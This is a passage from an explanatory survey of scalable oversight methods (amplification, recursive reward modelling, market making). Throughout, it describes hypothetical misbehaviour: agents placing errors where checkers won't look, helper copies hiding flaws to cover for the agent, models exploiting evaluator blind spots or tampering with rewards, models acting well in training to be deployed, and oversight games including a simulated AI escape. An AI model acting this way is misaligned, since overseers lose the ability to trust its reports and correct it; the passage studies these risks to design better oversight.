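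This is weak evidence against amplification. The players were inexperienced, and many of the 40 problems got little attention. The setup also differed from amplification, since players in a relay take turns adding to one document, whereas an amplified overseer sends out separate questions and gets back short answers. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on problems of this kind.

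Ought's next experiments used trees. One (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert who had read it made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Different people then judged each step without seeing the other steps, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. This is closer to approval than to imitation, because the judges were rating an argument someone else had written.

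On 49 claims, two-level trees were 69% accurate with the best settings for combining judgements. Ten of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and choosing settings the same way gave 55% accuracy even when judges saw only the claim and were guessing. Another reasonable choice of settings also reduced the accuracy of the two-level trees to 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about individual steps, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the method works.

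The mistakes are more informative than the accuracy figures. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. Quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support this, but the full review made clear that the characters were immature adults. No short quotation could correct the impression, because the evidence was spread across the review. In other cases, the smaller claims sounded relevant but left out one thing that the main claim needed, and judges didn't notice. Unlike a sum, a piece of prose can lose the context that gives it meaning when it is divided.

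### Language models that split their own tasks

Splitting tasks has since become a common way to get better results from language models. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use more computation when answering, divides the approaches by who splits the task. People can set the steps in advance, which suits routine work such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software. For less familiar tasks, the language model can help choose the steps. Either way, this is amplification without distillation unless developers also train a model on the combined result.

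Jain and colleagues trained an AI fact-checker to split a sentence into separate factual claims and check each one. It searches for evidence on each claim, picks out quotations and rates the claims one by one before it rates the sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker was more accurate than the human raters, but the search engine and the repeated runs also help, so we can't tell from its high accuracy how much splitting contributes.

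*D-CORE* (2026), a method for training models that solve problems with software tools, comes closer to the full loop. A model divides a request into subtasks, works through each one, and combines the results into a complete solution. The same model is then trained on that solution, so no stronger model is needed as a teacher. The model does subtasks in order when one depends on another, and can otherwise do them at the same time.

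*D-CORE* differs from amplification in two important ways. The model sees the correct answer to the whole request when it chooses the subtasks, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need that answer. The training examples also include the subtasks, because the aim is to teach the model to split problems, while distillation in the 2018 experiments taught the model to answer without them. *D-CORE* is good evidence that models can produce useful training material by splitting tasks, at least when someone already knows the answers. It doesn't test whether an overseer who lacks the answers can guide the process.

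### Questions that may not split

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised several objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which also includes Christiano's replies. In one objection, he imagined workers who each live for a single day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and just about able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks that has no simple everyday analogy. The only way he could see was for the workers to carry out, step by step, the thinking of a much cleverer system that none of them understood.

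Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be split, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks. He expected that people working together would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each person had very little time.

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification depends less on splitting questions well than the objection implies. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the model can still learn from their answers. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. The paper gives the example of an overseer choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The overseer could ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers would still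 require value judgements, such as how to weigh a cost today against one in twenty years, and the model would learn those from the overseer too.

A gain of 10% is enough for one round, but a powerful system would need gains to continue over many rounds. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Go-playing network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. Training a second network to copy the result of a long run, then running that network for even longer, will not improve play indefinitely if the original method has a ceiling. Google DeepMind trained its game-playing system AlphaZero in a similar loop, but could measure its progress by the games it won and lost. Amplification has no such outside score, so its developers might not notice when the answers stopped improving.

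The relay and the film reviews suggest that Yudkowsky's worry applies even to tasks much easier than advanced mathematics. The participants had little practice, so the results don't establish where the limit is. Hubinger points out that only the people who supply the training data need to be good at splitting questions, and they can train for it.

### Errors that compound

Every addition in the tree has to be right for the total to be right, unless two errors cancel out. If each addition is correct 99% of the time, the sum of eight numbers, which takes seven additions, is right about 93% of the time. A list of 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about 1 in 29,000.

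EleutherAI found a similar pattern in its *factored cognition* experiments, in which GPT-3, an early large language model, did arithmetic in nested steps. As the nesting got deeper, GPT-3 made more mistakes and gave more malformed replies, such as ones with unbalanced brackets. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but their errors still accumulate over longer chains of steps.

If three copies do each addition independently and the majority answer is used, the error rate per addition falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of a correct total for 1,024 numbers rises to about 74%. But copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

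In the 2018 experiments, the distilled model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been on problems one level easier, because it needed several correct replies at once. These losses stayed small enough for training to succeed. Some of the splitting programs also checked the model's replies. In the shortest-path task, the program tested whether the model's proposed next point was connected to the starting point, and returned a question mark instead of a guess if it wasn't. Checks like this work where a wrong reply is easy to recognise, but the film-review judges often couldn't recognise one.

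### Aims that no single person has

Even if every reply is honest and competent, the tree's combined work might serve a goal that nobody in it shares. Yudkowsky compares the tree to a group of decent people who each operate one part of a computer by hand. Their decency doesn't affect what the program does, because none of them knows what the program is for. Similarly, someone who doesn't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether its use in the tree is good or harmful.

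Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that harmful aims come from particular pressures, such as a search for whatever scores highest. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such search and to combine them in ways that don't introduce one. He accepted that if the people in the tree did set up a dangerous search, the original problem would return.

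One such pressure could arise without anyone intending it, even though nobody in HCH earns a reward for persuading others. Suppose that a person low in the tree, asked for a minor fact, replies that whoever posed the main question urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is gripping, the next person may pass it upwards. A very large tree would contain many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people found hardest to ignore, whether or not they were true.

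Hubinger is more hopeful, because developers can control what the people in the tree do and so might prevent this kind of selection. Restricting the form of the replies would also help, since a sub-answer that has to be a number can't contain a gripping argument. The transport example can't work under that restriction, because the overseer needs to read reasons as well as figures.

### The cost of imitation

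*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as building AI assistants that can compete with systems built without safety precautions. Imitation may be an inefficient way to get there. Yudkowsky argues that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him.

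If the copy isn't exact, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of a good person that was slightly less clever and otherwise the same. A copy that merely passed for a person in conversation could have any harmful property that a human examiner would miss.

Christiano replied that he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and that his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer, able to examine the model's inner workings, could detect harmful side effects. He also hoped that other methods could find the situations where the model was most likely to behave badly. He described both as hard problems. Under this plan, imitation loses much of its appeal, because safety depends on how well the overseer can judge the model.

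Current training methods make this harder. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that amplification promises safety because everything the stronger model can do comes from human supervision. They note that this approach assumes a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Developers now give a model most of its abilities first, in pretraining, and adjust its behaviour afterwards. The model in the 2018 experiments began by answering at random, but a pretrained model starts with abilities that no overseer taught it. If it can already add eight numbers more reliably than the overseer can combine two halves, training it to imitate the overseer will make it worse. Rewarding the model for good answers avoids that loss, but requires an overseer who can recognise them.

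## Recursive reward modelling: AI help in judging AI work

Recursive reward modelling gives human evaluators AI helpers so that they can recognise good work they couldn't judge alone. Leike and colleagues designed it for tasks where training on a reward model fails because people can't tell good behaviour from bad. Such tasks may involve machine code, a company's computer network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the gene's effects appear only later.

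### Training the helpers first

Developers first use a reward model to train an agent, A₁, whose work people can judge for themselves. A₁ then helps people judge a second agent, A₂, which has a broader task. It might supply background information, summarise long material, solve sub-problems or interpret A₂'s internal workings. A₂ can then help people judge A₃, and so on. People still give feedback at every level, but they do a smaller share of the evaluation themselves each time.

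Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Evaluators can't read every draft in full, so AI helpers summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and comment on the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also judge how well a helper does them.

One commenter in *New safety research agenda*, an online discussion of the 2018 proposal, questioned whether the idea was new, since Christiano had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively. Leike and colleagues call their proposal an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

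### A helper for half of the sum

In the addition example, suppose the dishonest agent again answers 43. The overseer asks for a subtotal for each half, and the agent gives 20 and 23. The overseer confirms that these add up to 43, then sends the second half of the list, 5, 1, 9 and 6, to a helper. An honest helper replies that they total 21, so the overseer rejects the answer and the agent gets no reward.

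The overseer has done one addition but has taken the figure of 21 on trust. The helper can remove the need for trust by pointing to a mistake the overseer can check, such as a step in the agent's working that says 9 + 6 = 17. But when the helper reports that it found no mistakes, the overseer has nothing specific to check and must either believe the helper or redo the work.

If the overseer had sent only the first half, the helper would have confirmed the 20 and missed the lie. An agent that learns which half the helper checks can put its errors in the other half. Choosing the half at random would catch this agent half the time, which is enough to make honesty earn more reward, but many false answers would still go undetected. Leike and colleagues warn that evaluation has to cover every aspect of the work, because training can push the agent in an arbitrary direction on anything the evaluators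 neglect. They suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up an evaluation and another could look for what the proposal leaves out.

The overseer can train this helper without further assistance, because adding four numbers takes only three steps. A helper that adds 500 numbers would need another helper to check its work, and so on down to lists short enough for the overseer to check alone.

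### Two assumptions and two hard cases

The recursion works only if judging a result is easier than producing it and each helper's job is simpler and narrower than the task being evaluated.

Leike and colleagues support the first assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. No known method quickly finds a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, in every case where such a trip exists. But if someone proposes a trip, checking it is easy. With a helper, people can in principle judge harder problems, of the form

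∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

The formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) means that there is a plan x that passes the evaluator's test φ whatever objection y anyone raises. The agent looks for the plan, the helper looks for the strongest objection, and the evaluator has to consider only that plan and objection. Each further level of helpers adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". The analogy assumes that the agent finds the best plan and the helper finds the strongest objection, though training does not guarantee that either will.

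Yes-or-no questions are a hard case for the first assumption. Judging a one-word answer to whether a program has a security flaw takes as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues accept this exception, but argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the agent must also explain its answer. That works well when the answer is yes, because the agent can point to the flaw, but an explanation for a no has to cover the whole program. An explanation also gives a dishonest agent room to persuade the evaluator, as in consultancy.

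The second assumption looks doubtful for another of their examples, an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper can check whether the paper is clear without much research skill. But judging whether the result is new requires knowing the field, and judging whether it is right may require spotting a flaw in the experiment that the agent missed. If that takes as much skill as the research, people will find the helper no easier to judge than the agent. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers routinely assess papers with much less effort than it takes to write them. But peer reviewers are usually researchers themselves, so while this is evidence that reviewing takes less time, it is weaker evidence that reviewing takes less expertise.

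### Rewarding good work instead of copying it

As in approval-based amplification, the overseer only has to judge the agent's answer, so the agent can find solutions that no evaluator would have thought of. Leike and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. An evaluator who could see the move's effect would have rewarded it, even though no overseer would have supplied it as an example to copy.

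The same freedom lets the agent exploit the evaluators' mistakes. If they consistently miss a kind of error that makes work look better to them, training will reinforce it. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the feedback or with the software that computes the reward. Better evaluation can correct a mistaken score, but preventing tampering also requires secure software.

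### Summaries of books the evaluators hadn't read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried much of the procedure on a real task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until it had one for the whole book.

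Human labellers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model summaries, and a reward model was trained on their choices. At the higher levels, the labellers compared each summary only with the shorter summaries it drew on, so they never had to read the book. Collecting the same training data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

Wu and colleagues describe the method as amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They say it is also recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help people judge the higher-level ones. They trained the model on each summary's own reward and passed none back from the levels above. The model therefore couldn't earn more for a passage summary by making a later summary look better than it was.

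To test the summaries, they took 40 popular books published in 2020 and paid two people to read each one and rate its summaries. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on over 15%. On average, its summaries were still significantly worse than the human readers' and often read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than those at any single step because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller with only the same passage had little chance of noticing the mistake, and a labeller at the next level saw only the summary. The method also handles details poorly when they become important only later, as in a mystery novel. The helpers' jobs in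 this experiment were simpler than the whole task partly because they left out context the evaluators needed.

The experiment also compared learning from judgements with learning by imitation. Labellers could compare two passage summaries in a third of the time it took to write one. Small models learned about equally well from either kind of data at first, but after 10,000 to 20,000 written examples, adding comparisons was much more useful than adding written examples. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained to imitate 20,000 written summaries. This supports the claim that judgements can improve a model more than imitation can, at least on passages short enough for labellers to judge well.

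### Models that write critiques

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) listed recursive reward modelling among the techniques the company wanted to use to help people evaluate models. OpenAI's researchers concentrated on helper models that write critiques of another model's work.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), human labellers looked for flaws in summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Those shown up to eight critiques by a model found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The share of their criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it.

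The help also lowered the ratings, which could serve as a training reward. Unaided labellers criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while labellers with help criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the models' critiques covered all the flaws the models could detect. They had each model write pairs of answers and choose the better one in two ways: by its own yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer was flawed, and by how serious people judged its written critiques to be. For summaries, the yes-or-no judgement chose better answers, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The models apparently detected some flaws that their critiques left out, so training a larger model may not produce a helper that reports every flaw it detects.

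McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in computer code. Human raters can't always tell a real bug from one the critic has invented, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, describe them, and then rate critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse.

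On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers didn't involve code. When the critic flagged a problem and a person reviewed the answer with the critique, the rating fell substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, this happened in only 6% of cases. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the first group included only answers it had flagged.

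CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and raised fewer false alarms. Longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know what balance would be best for training. They did not train a coding model on the improved judgements, and they describe critique as "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling.

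### Who rewards the helpers?

A helper rewarded for pleasing evaluators has the same incentive as a consultant to say whatever the evaluators will believe. Inserting known bugs reduces this problem because the evaluators then know about at least one real flaw. But a critic can still add plausible false complaints, and people can insert only the kinds of flaw they understand. The inserted bugs also differed from models' natural errors, so a critic could learn to report the inserted bugs and miss the natural errors.

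Developers can also reward a critique for improving the agent's answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for critics. The first is a rating of the critique itself, on qualities such as importance and faithfulness. The second depends on whether the agent's revised answer is better than its original, and the judge never sees the critique. The third is based on both the critique and the revision. Hiding the critique stops the critic from persuading the judge directly, but the judge still has to recognise a better answer.

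*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewards a critic with 1 if the agent it advised completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. This removes the incentive to impress an evaluator, but it requires an independent measure of success, which is missing in the tasks recursive reward modelling is meant for.

The helper's aims matter too. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agents could share parameters or be copies of one model. If that model wanted flawed work to pass, the copy acting as helper could stay silent about the flaws. Rewarding the helper for each flaw that evaluators confirm gives it a reason to expose the agent, much as in debate. This works only if the helper cares more about its own reward than about the agent's success. If it doesn't, evaluators would struggle to tell, because a helper that hides flaws looks the same as one that found none.

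### Critiques of critiques

People who can't judge a critique might still be able to judge a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others first read two people's answers and reasoning, and a third group also read two critiques of those answers. On two of the tests, a fourth group also read critiques of the critiques.

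On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels. Reaching the last level took about as much work as seven direct answers, but a majority vote among seven direct answers was right only 86% of the time. On a test of English reading, the last level reached 67%, against 57% for the vote. The added work alone therefore does not explain the gains.

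The results were less consistent when Qwen2.5, a family of open models, wrote the answers and critiques for harder questions. On mathematics, the largest model tested was right 63% of the time and unaided people 44%. People who read two of the model's answers reached 69%, those who also read critiques reached 70%, and those who read critiques of critiques reached 66%. On an English test, people who read critiques of critiques were the most accurate, at 72%. Each figure comes from only a few dozen questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

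When a model critiqued its own answers, extra levels of critique usually added little. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly 98.4% of the time after reading two correct answers of its own, 55.5% of the time when one of the two was wrong, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Two further levels of critique did not help, and the model still answered correctly less than 2% of the time after reading two wrong answers. Much stronger models now exist, so the exact figures are out of date, but a helper that shares the agent's blind spots will approve the same mistakes at every level, even if it is honest.

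### Showing evidence or a verdict

Even an accurate and honest helper can make an evaluator's judgement worse. Jain and colleagues tested ways of combining human raters with an AI fact-checker. The AI was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

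They then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Only a list of search results with selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64%, close to the 62% without help.

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Showing them two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt. With evidence-only help for the difficult sentences, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%.

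The evidence stopped helping as the raters gained practice and their unaided accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from this and related work that people's raw accuracy matters less than how the help is designed and which items go to people. Developers who use recursive reward modelling would have to keep testing both choices as evaluators and helpers change.

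### Chains of overseers

Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent. If developers could keep these errors within bounds, they could argue that each agent was safe because the one before it was. But the risk of failure compounds with each step, as it does in amplification.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how such chains would perform. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and had language models play four games. Depending on the game, the overseer had to judge a debate, find malicious code, identify the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

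They related success in each game to a model's general ability, measured in Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead can expect to win about 91% of games. They then calculated the best chain from a trusted model to a much stronger one, where each model that passes oversight becomes the overseer of the next. Adding steps to the chain narrows the gap between each model and its overseer but creates more chances to fail.

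| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time, though it is far higher than the rates in the other games. The trend for debate was more encouraging on one set of questions, where stronger judges did better but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In the malicious-code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write malicious code that worked.

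Engels and colleagues measured single contests and calculated the results for chains by assuming the steps are independent. They told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and trained no reward models or helpers. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often recursive reward modelling would fail, but the calculation shows how reliable each step would have to be.

### AI evaluators in current training

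Using AI to evaluate models has become a normal part of training. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that one of the two main methods of alignment training is to check a model's actions against a preference model, a written specification or a "constitution", and reward it accordingly. The evaluator is usually an AI. OpenAI considers this method very effective in the average case but potentially brittle, because the results depend on which situations the training covers and how well the model generalises from them.

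In recursive reward modelling, AI helpers would assist human evaluators, who would still make the judgement. In the method OpenAI describes, an AI usually judges the work, and people influence its judgement mainly through the specification or the preference data. Its errors directly affect the reward unless someone checks the evaluator.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that OpenAI's reward models can pick up quirks of the labelling process and biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people, from human preference data. They developed a method that turns a reward model into a readable list of criteria, so that people can inspect what it rewards. Recursive reward modelling also calls for this kind of help, but in judging the agent instead of the reward model.

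In a 2026 project on automating alignment research, Anthropic instead chose problems whose results it could measure with existing benchmarks, partly because people could miss the errors of an AI doing the research on tasks that are hard to supervise. It counts scalable oversight among those tasks. Automating research on recursive reward modelling would therefore require some of the help with evaluation that the research is meant to provide.

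*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Companies publish few details of their training, so some may be using one without disclosing it.

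## Market making: predicting where the overseer's opinion will settle

Market making splits the agent's job between a market maker, which forecasts the overseer's final opinion, and a trader, which looks for arguments that will change the forecast. Neither is assigned an answer to defend. After training, developers keep only the market maker, so users get a forecast of their own considered opinion without reading the arguments that would lead them to it.

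### The training procedure

*AI safety via market making* starts with yes-or-no questions. Training on one question goes as follows:

1. The market maker reads the question and gives a probability, p₀, that the overseer will finally answer yes.
2. The trader, which can query the market maker, writes an argument.
3. The training program adds the argument to the question. The market maker reads both and makes a new forecast, p₁.
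4. The trader writes another argument, and the two continue until the forecast stops changing or they reach a limit on rounds.
5. The overseer reads the question with all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Training then adjusts each model to reduce a loss, a number that is lower when the model has done better. At each step t the losses are

market maker: −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

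trader: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The market maker's loss is smallest when its forecast equals the overseer's final opinion. If the overseer ends up 90% sure, the loss is 0.55 for a forecast of 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.47 for 99%, using natural logarithms. If the overseer's final opinion varies from run to run, the best forecast is its average. Every forecast, including the one the market maker made before it had seen any arguments, is scored against the same final opinion. The market maker therefore learns to answer without the arguments, and the overseer has to give only one judgement per question.

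The trader's loss falls as the forecast moves further in either direction. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.3, and so does moving it from 0.6 to 0.3. No forecast follows the last argument, so the loss can use the overseer's final opinion instead.

For open questions, the market maker assigns a probability to every answer the overseer might write, which language models can already do. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the answer the overseer wrote. The trader's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ new × log(new / old), over all possible answers. This measures how poor the old forecast is if the new one is right.

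Hubinger thinks market making has an advantage over debate on open questions. A debate shows the judge the best case for two positions, whereas the market maker has to account for any argument that could change the overseer's mind. Its forecast should therefore be closer to what the overseer would conclude on reflection, though the overseer could still be wrong.

### The market behind the name

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50% chance. Suppose a trader with $100 can also change how likely the event is. At 50 cents, the money buys 200 "yes" shares or 200 "no" shares. An action that raises the chance to 80% makes the "yes" shares worth $160 on average, while one that lowers it to 10% makes the "no" shares worth $180. The trader does better with the action that moves the probability further.

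A trader with budget B makes an expected profit of B(q − p)/p by raising the probability from p to q, and B(p − q)/(1 − p) by lowering it. Both profits grow with the distance moved, like the trader's reward in market making. But at a price of 80 cents, a trader with $100 expects to make $50 by lowering the probability ten points and only $12.50 by raising it ten points. A real market pays extra for moving against a confident forecast, while the simple version of market making gives a reward of 0.1 for either move.

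If traders who can influence an event leave its price alone, they probably have no action that would move it much. In market making, the event is the overseer finally answering yes, and the actions are arguments. Suppose the forecast is 70% and some unused argument would lower it to 20%. The trader would use that argument and earn 0.5, and a market maker that has learned to predict this would start at 20%. So a settled forecast is roughly what the overseer would think after hearing every argument, including those nobody has made.

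Once the forecast settles, no single argument would move it. However, two arguments that persuade only in combination could still do so, unless the trader can fit both into one message.

### Asking whether the numbers add up to 41

In the addition example, suppose the question is whether 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9 and 6 add up to 41. Early in training, the market maker gives a 30% chance that the overseer will say yes. The trader could earn up to 0.7 by arguing for yes but at most 0.3 by arguing for no, so it sets out all seven additions, each of which the overseer can check. The market maker then raises its forecast to 98%, and the trader earns 0.68.

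Now that the forecast is right, only a misleading argument can move it far. The trader might claim that 9 and 6 make 17, so the total is 43. If the market maker expects the overseer to check this, the forecast doesn't change and the trader earns nothing. If the forecast drops to 40%, the trader can earn 0.58 with its next argument by pointing out that 9 and 6 make 15. After many such questions, the market maker should answer 98% as soon as it reads the list.

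The overseer had to check seven additions to sum eight numbers, and would have to check 1,023 to sum 1,024. A debate that keeps halving the list needs only three additions for eight numbers and ten for 1,024. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the difference in a comment under *AI safety via market making*. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but in market making the overseer has to reach the right answer from the arguments, and so has no reason to trust a trader's figure for half the list. Hubinger proposed letting traders cite the market maker's own predictions for the two halves, and the overseer would then have to rely on those predictions.

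### Paying a liar to change your mind

The idea of rewarding someone for changing your mind goes back to Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines that you want to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from an expert you don't trust. You can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show you and could probably make a case for either answer. You can't make payment depend on whether the expert's answer is true, because you don't know the true answer yourself.

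Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time you change your mind within a fixed period. If the expert's remaining evidence would change your mind again, the expert loses a payment by holding it back. The most profitable strategy therefore leaves you with the conclusion that the evidence as a whole supports, though you may not have seen every piece. You don't have to reason perfectly, as long as there is some chance that the full evidence would change your mind.

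The buyer could cheat by learning the truth and never admitting to a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace suggests tying the stated belief to an action or a bet. For example, if the buyer says a plan is bad, the buyer must drop it when the period ends. Grace thinks the scheme would work even for questions about what someone ought to do, because the expert doesn't need to share or understand the buyer's values.

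Paul Christiano eventually concluded that the scheme was untenable because the expert would sell the information in very small pieces. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan is good. The expert has two reports in favour, each of which multiplies the odds by nine, and two against, each of which cancels a favourable one. If the expert alternates them, the buyer's estimate rises from 20% to 69% and falls back twice, so it changes four times. Showing both favourable reports together and then both unfavourable ones would change it only twice.

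Paying for the size of each change, as market making does, doesn't remove this incentive. The alternating order moves the buyer's belief by a total of 1.97, compared with 1.51 for the two bundles. Cutting a large body of mixed evidence into four times as many pieces roughly halves each movement, so the expert's total pay about doubles while the buyer learns nothing extra. If rounds are limited, the expert may also run out of them before selling important evidence.

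### A trader that doesn't plan ahead

Hubinger proposes per-step myopia, as in imitative amplification, so that the trader's objective depends only on how far its current argument will move the forecast. In the example, a myopic trader shows both favourable reports at once instead of saving one for later, because together they move the belief by 0.75 and one alone moves it by 0.49. The next argument can then bring in both unfavourable reports.

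Hubinger considers market making's need for myopia an advantage. He argues that almost any approach needs some form of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that cares about reward beyond the current episode might behave well during training so that developers deploy it, then pursue other aims. Debate therefore needs per-episode myopia, meaning that each debater cares only about winning the current debate.

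He expects per-step myopia to be easier to verify. A debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate, so an inspector would need to find out whether the planning stops when the debate ends. A market maker or trader shouldn't plan over several steps, so any sign that it does would be a warning. This is a plausible argument about what an inspector would look for, but it assumes tools that can find planning inside a model.

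The market maker needs checking too, since it is the model people will use. A forecast can affect the opinion it predicts, so a market maker that looked ahead might choose self-fulfilling forecasts. One commenter imagined it telling the overseer to run out of the room, so that the overseer would read no more arguments and the forecast would never have to change. A myopic market maker would predict the overseer's future opinion without trying to bring it about.

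To encourage myopia, Hubinger adds a penalty to each model's loss. The overseer estimates the probability that the model is not myopic, and a higher estimate means a higher loss. The market maker helps with this estimate, so it helps to judge its own safety. Hubinger hopes that checking from early in training will catch planning before the model becomes deceptive. The scheme also requires training the market maker on questions about oversight so that its help is useful.

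### Cross-examining earlier traders

Myopia stops the trader from rationing evidence, but a myopic trader can still lie if the lie moves the forecast. To discourage this, Hubinger attaches to each argument a copy of the trader saved when it wrote the argument. The trader at the next step can question the copy or examine its internal workings for signs that it knew the argument was false.

Suppose one trader's lie raises the forecast from 30% to 80%, and the next trader exposes it, returning the forecast to 30%. Both traders earn 0.5, and the one that lied keeps its reward. The market maker deters lying by learning that lies get caught and won't affect the overseer's final opinion. It then stops moving the forecast in response to them, so lying earns nothing.

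Shah described a misleading argument that would be a good test. There are 100 numbers that add up to about 1,000. A trader says it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. Both numbers are on the list and the arithmetic is correct, but they are among the largest and the trader didn't pick them at random. A later trader could ask the saved copy how it chose them, or look for the answer in its internal workings.

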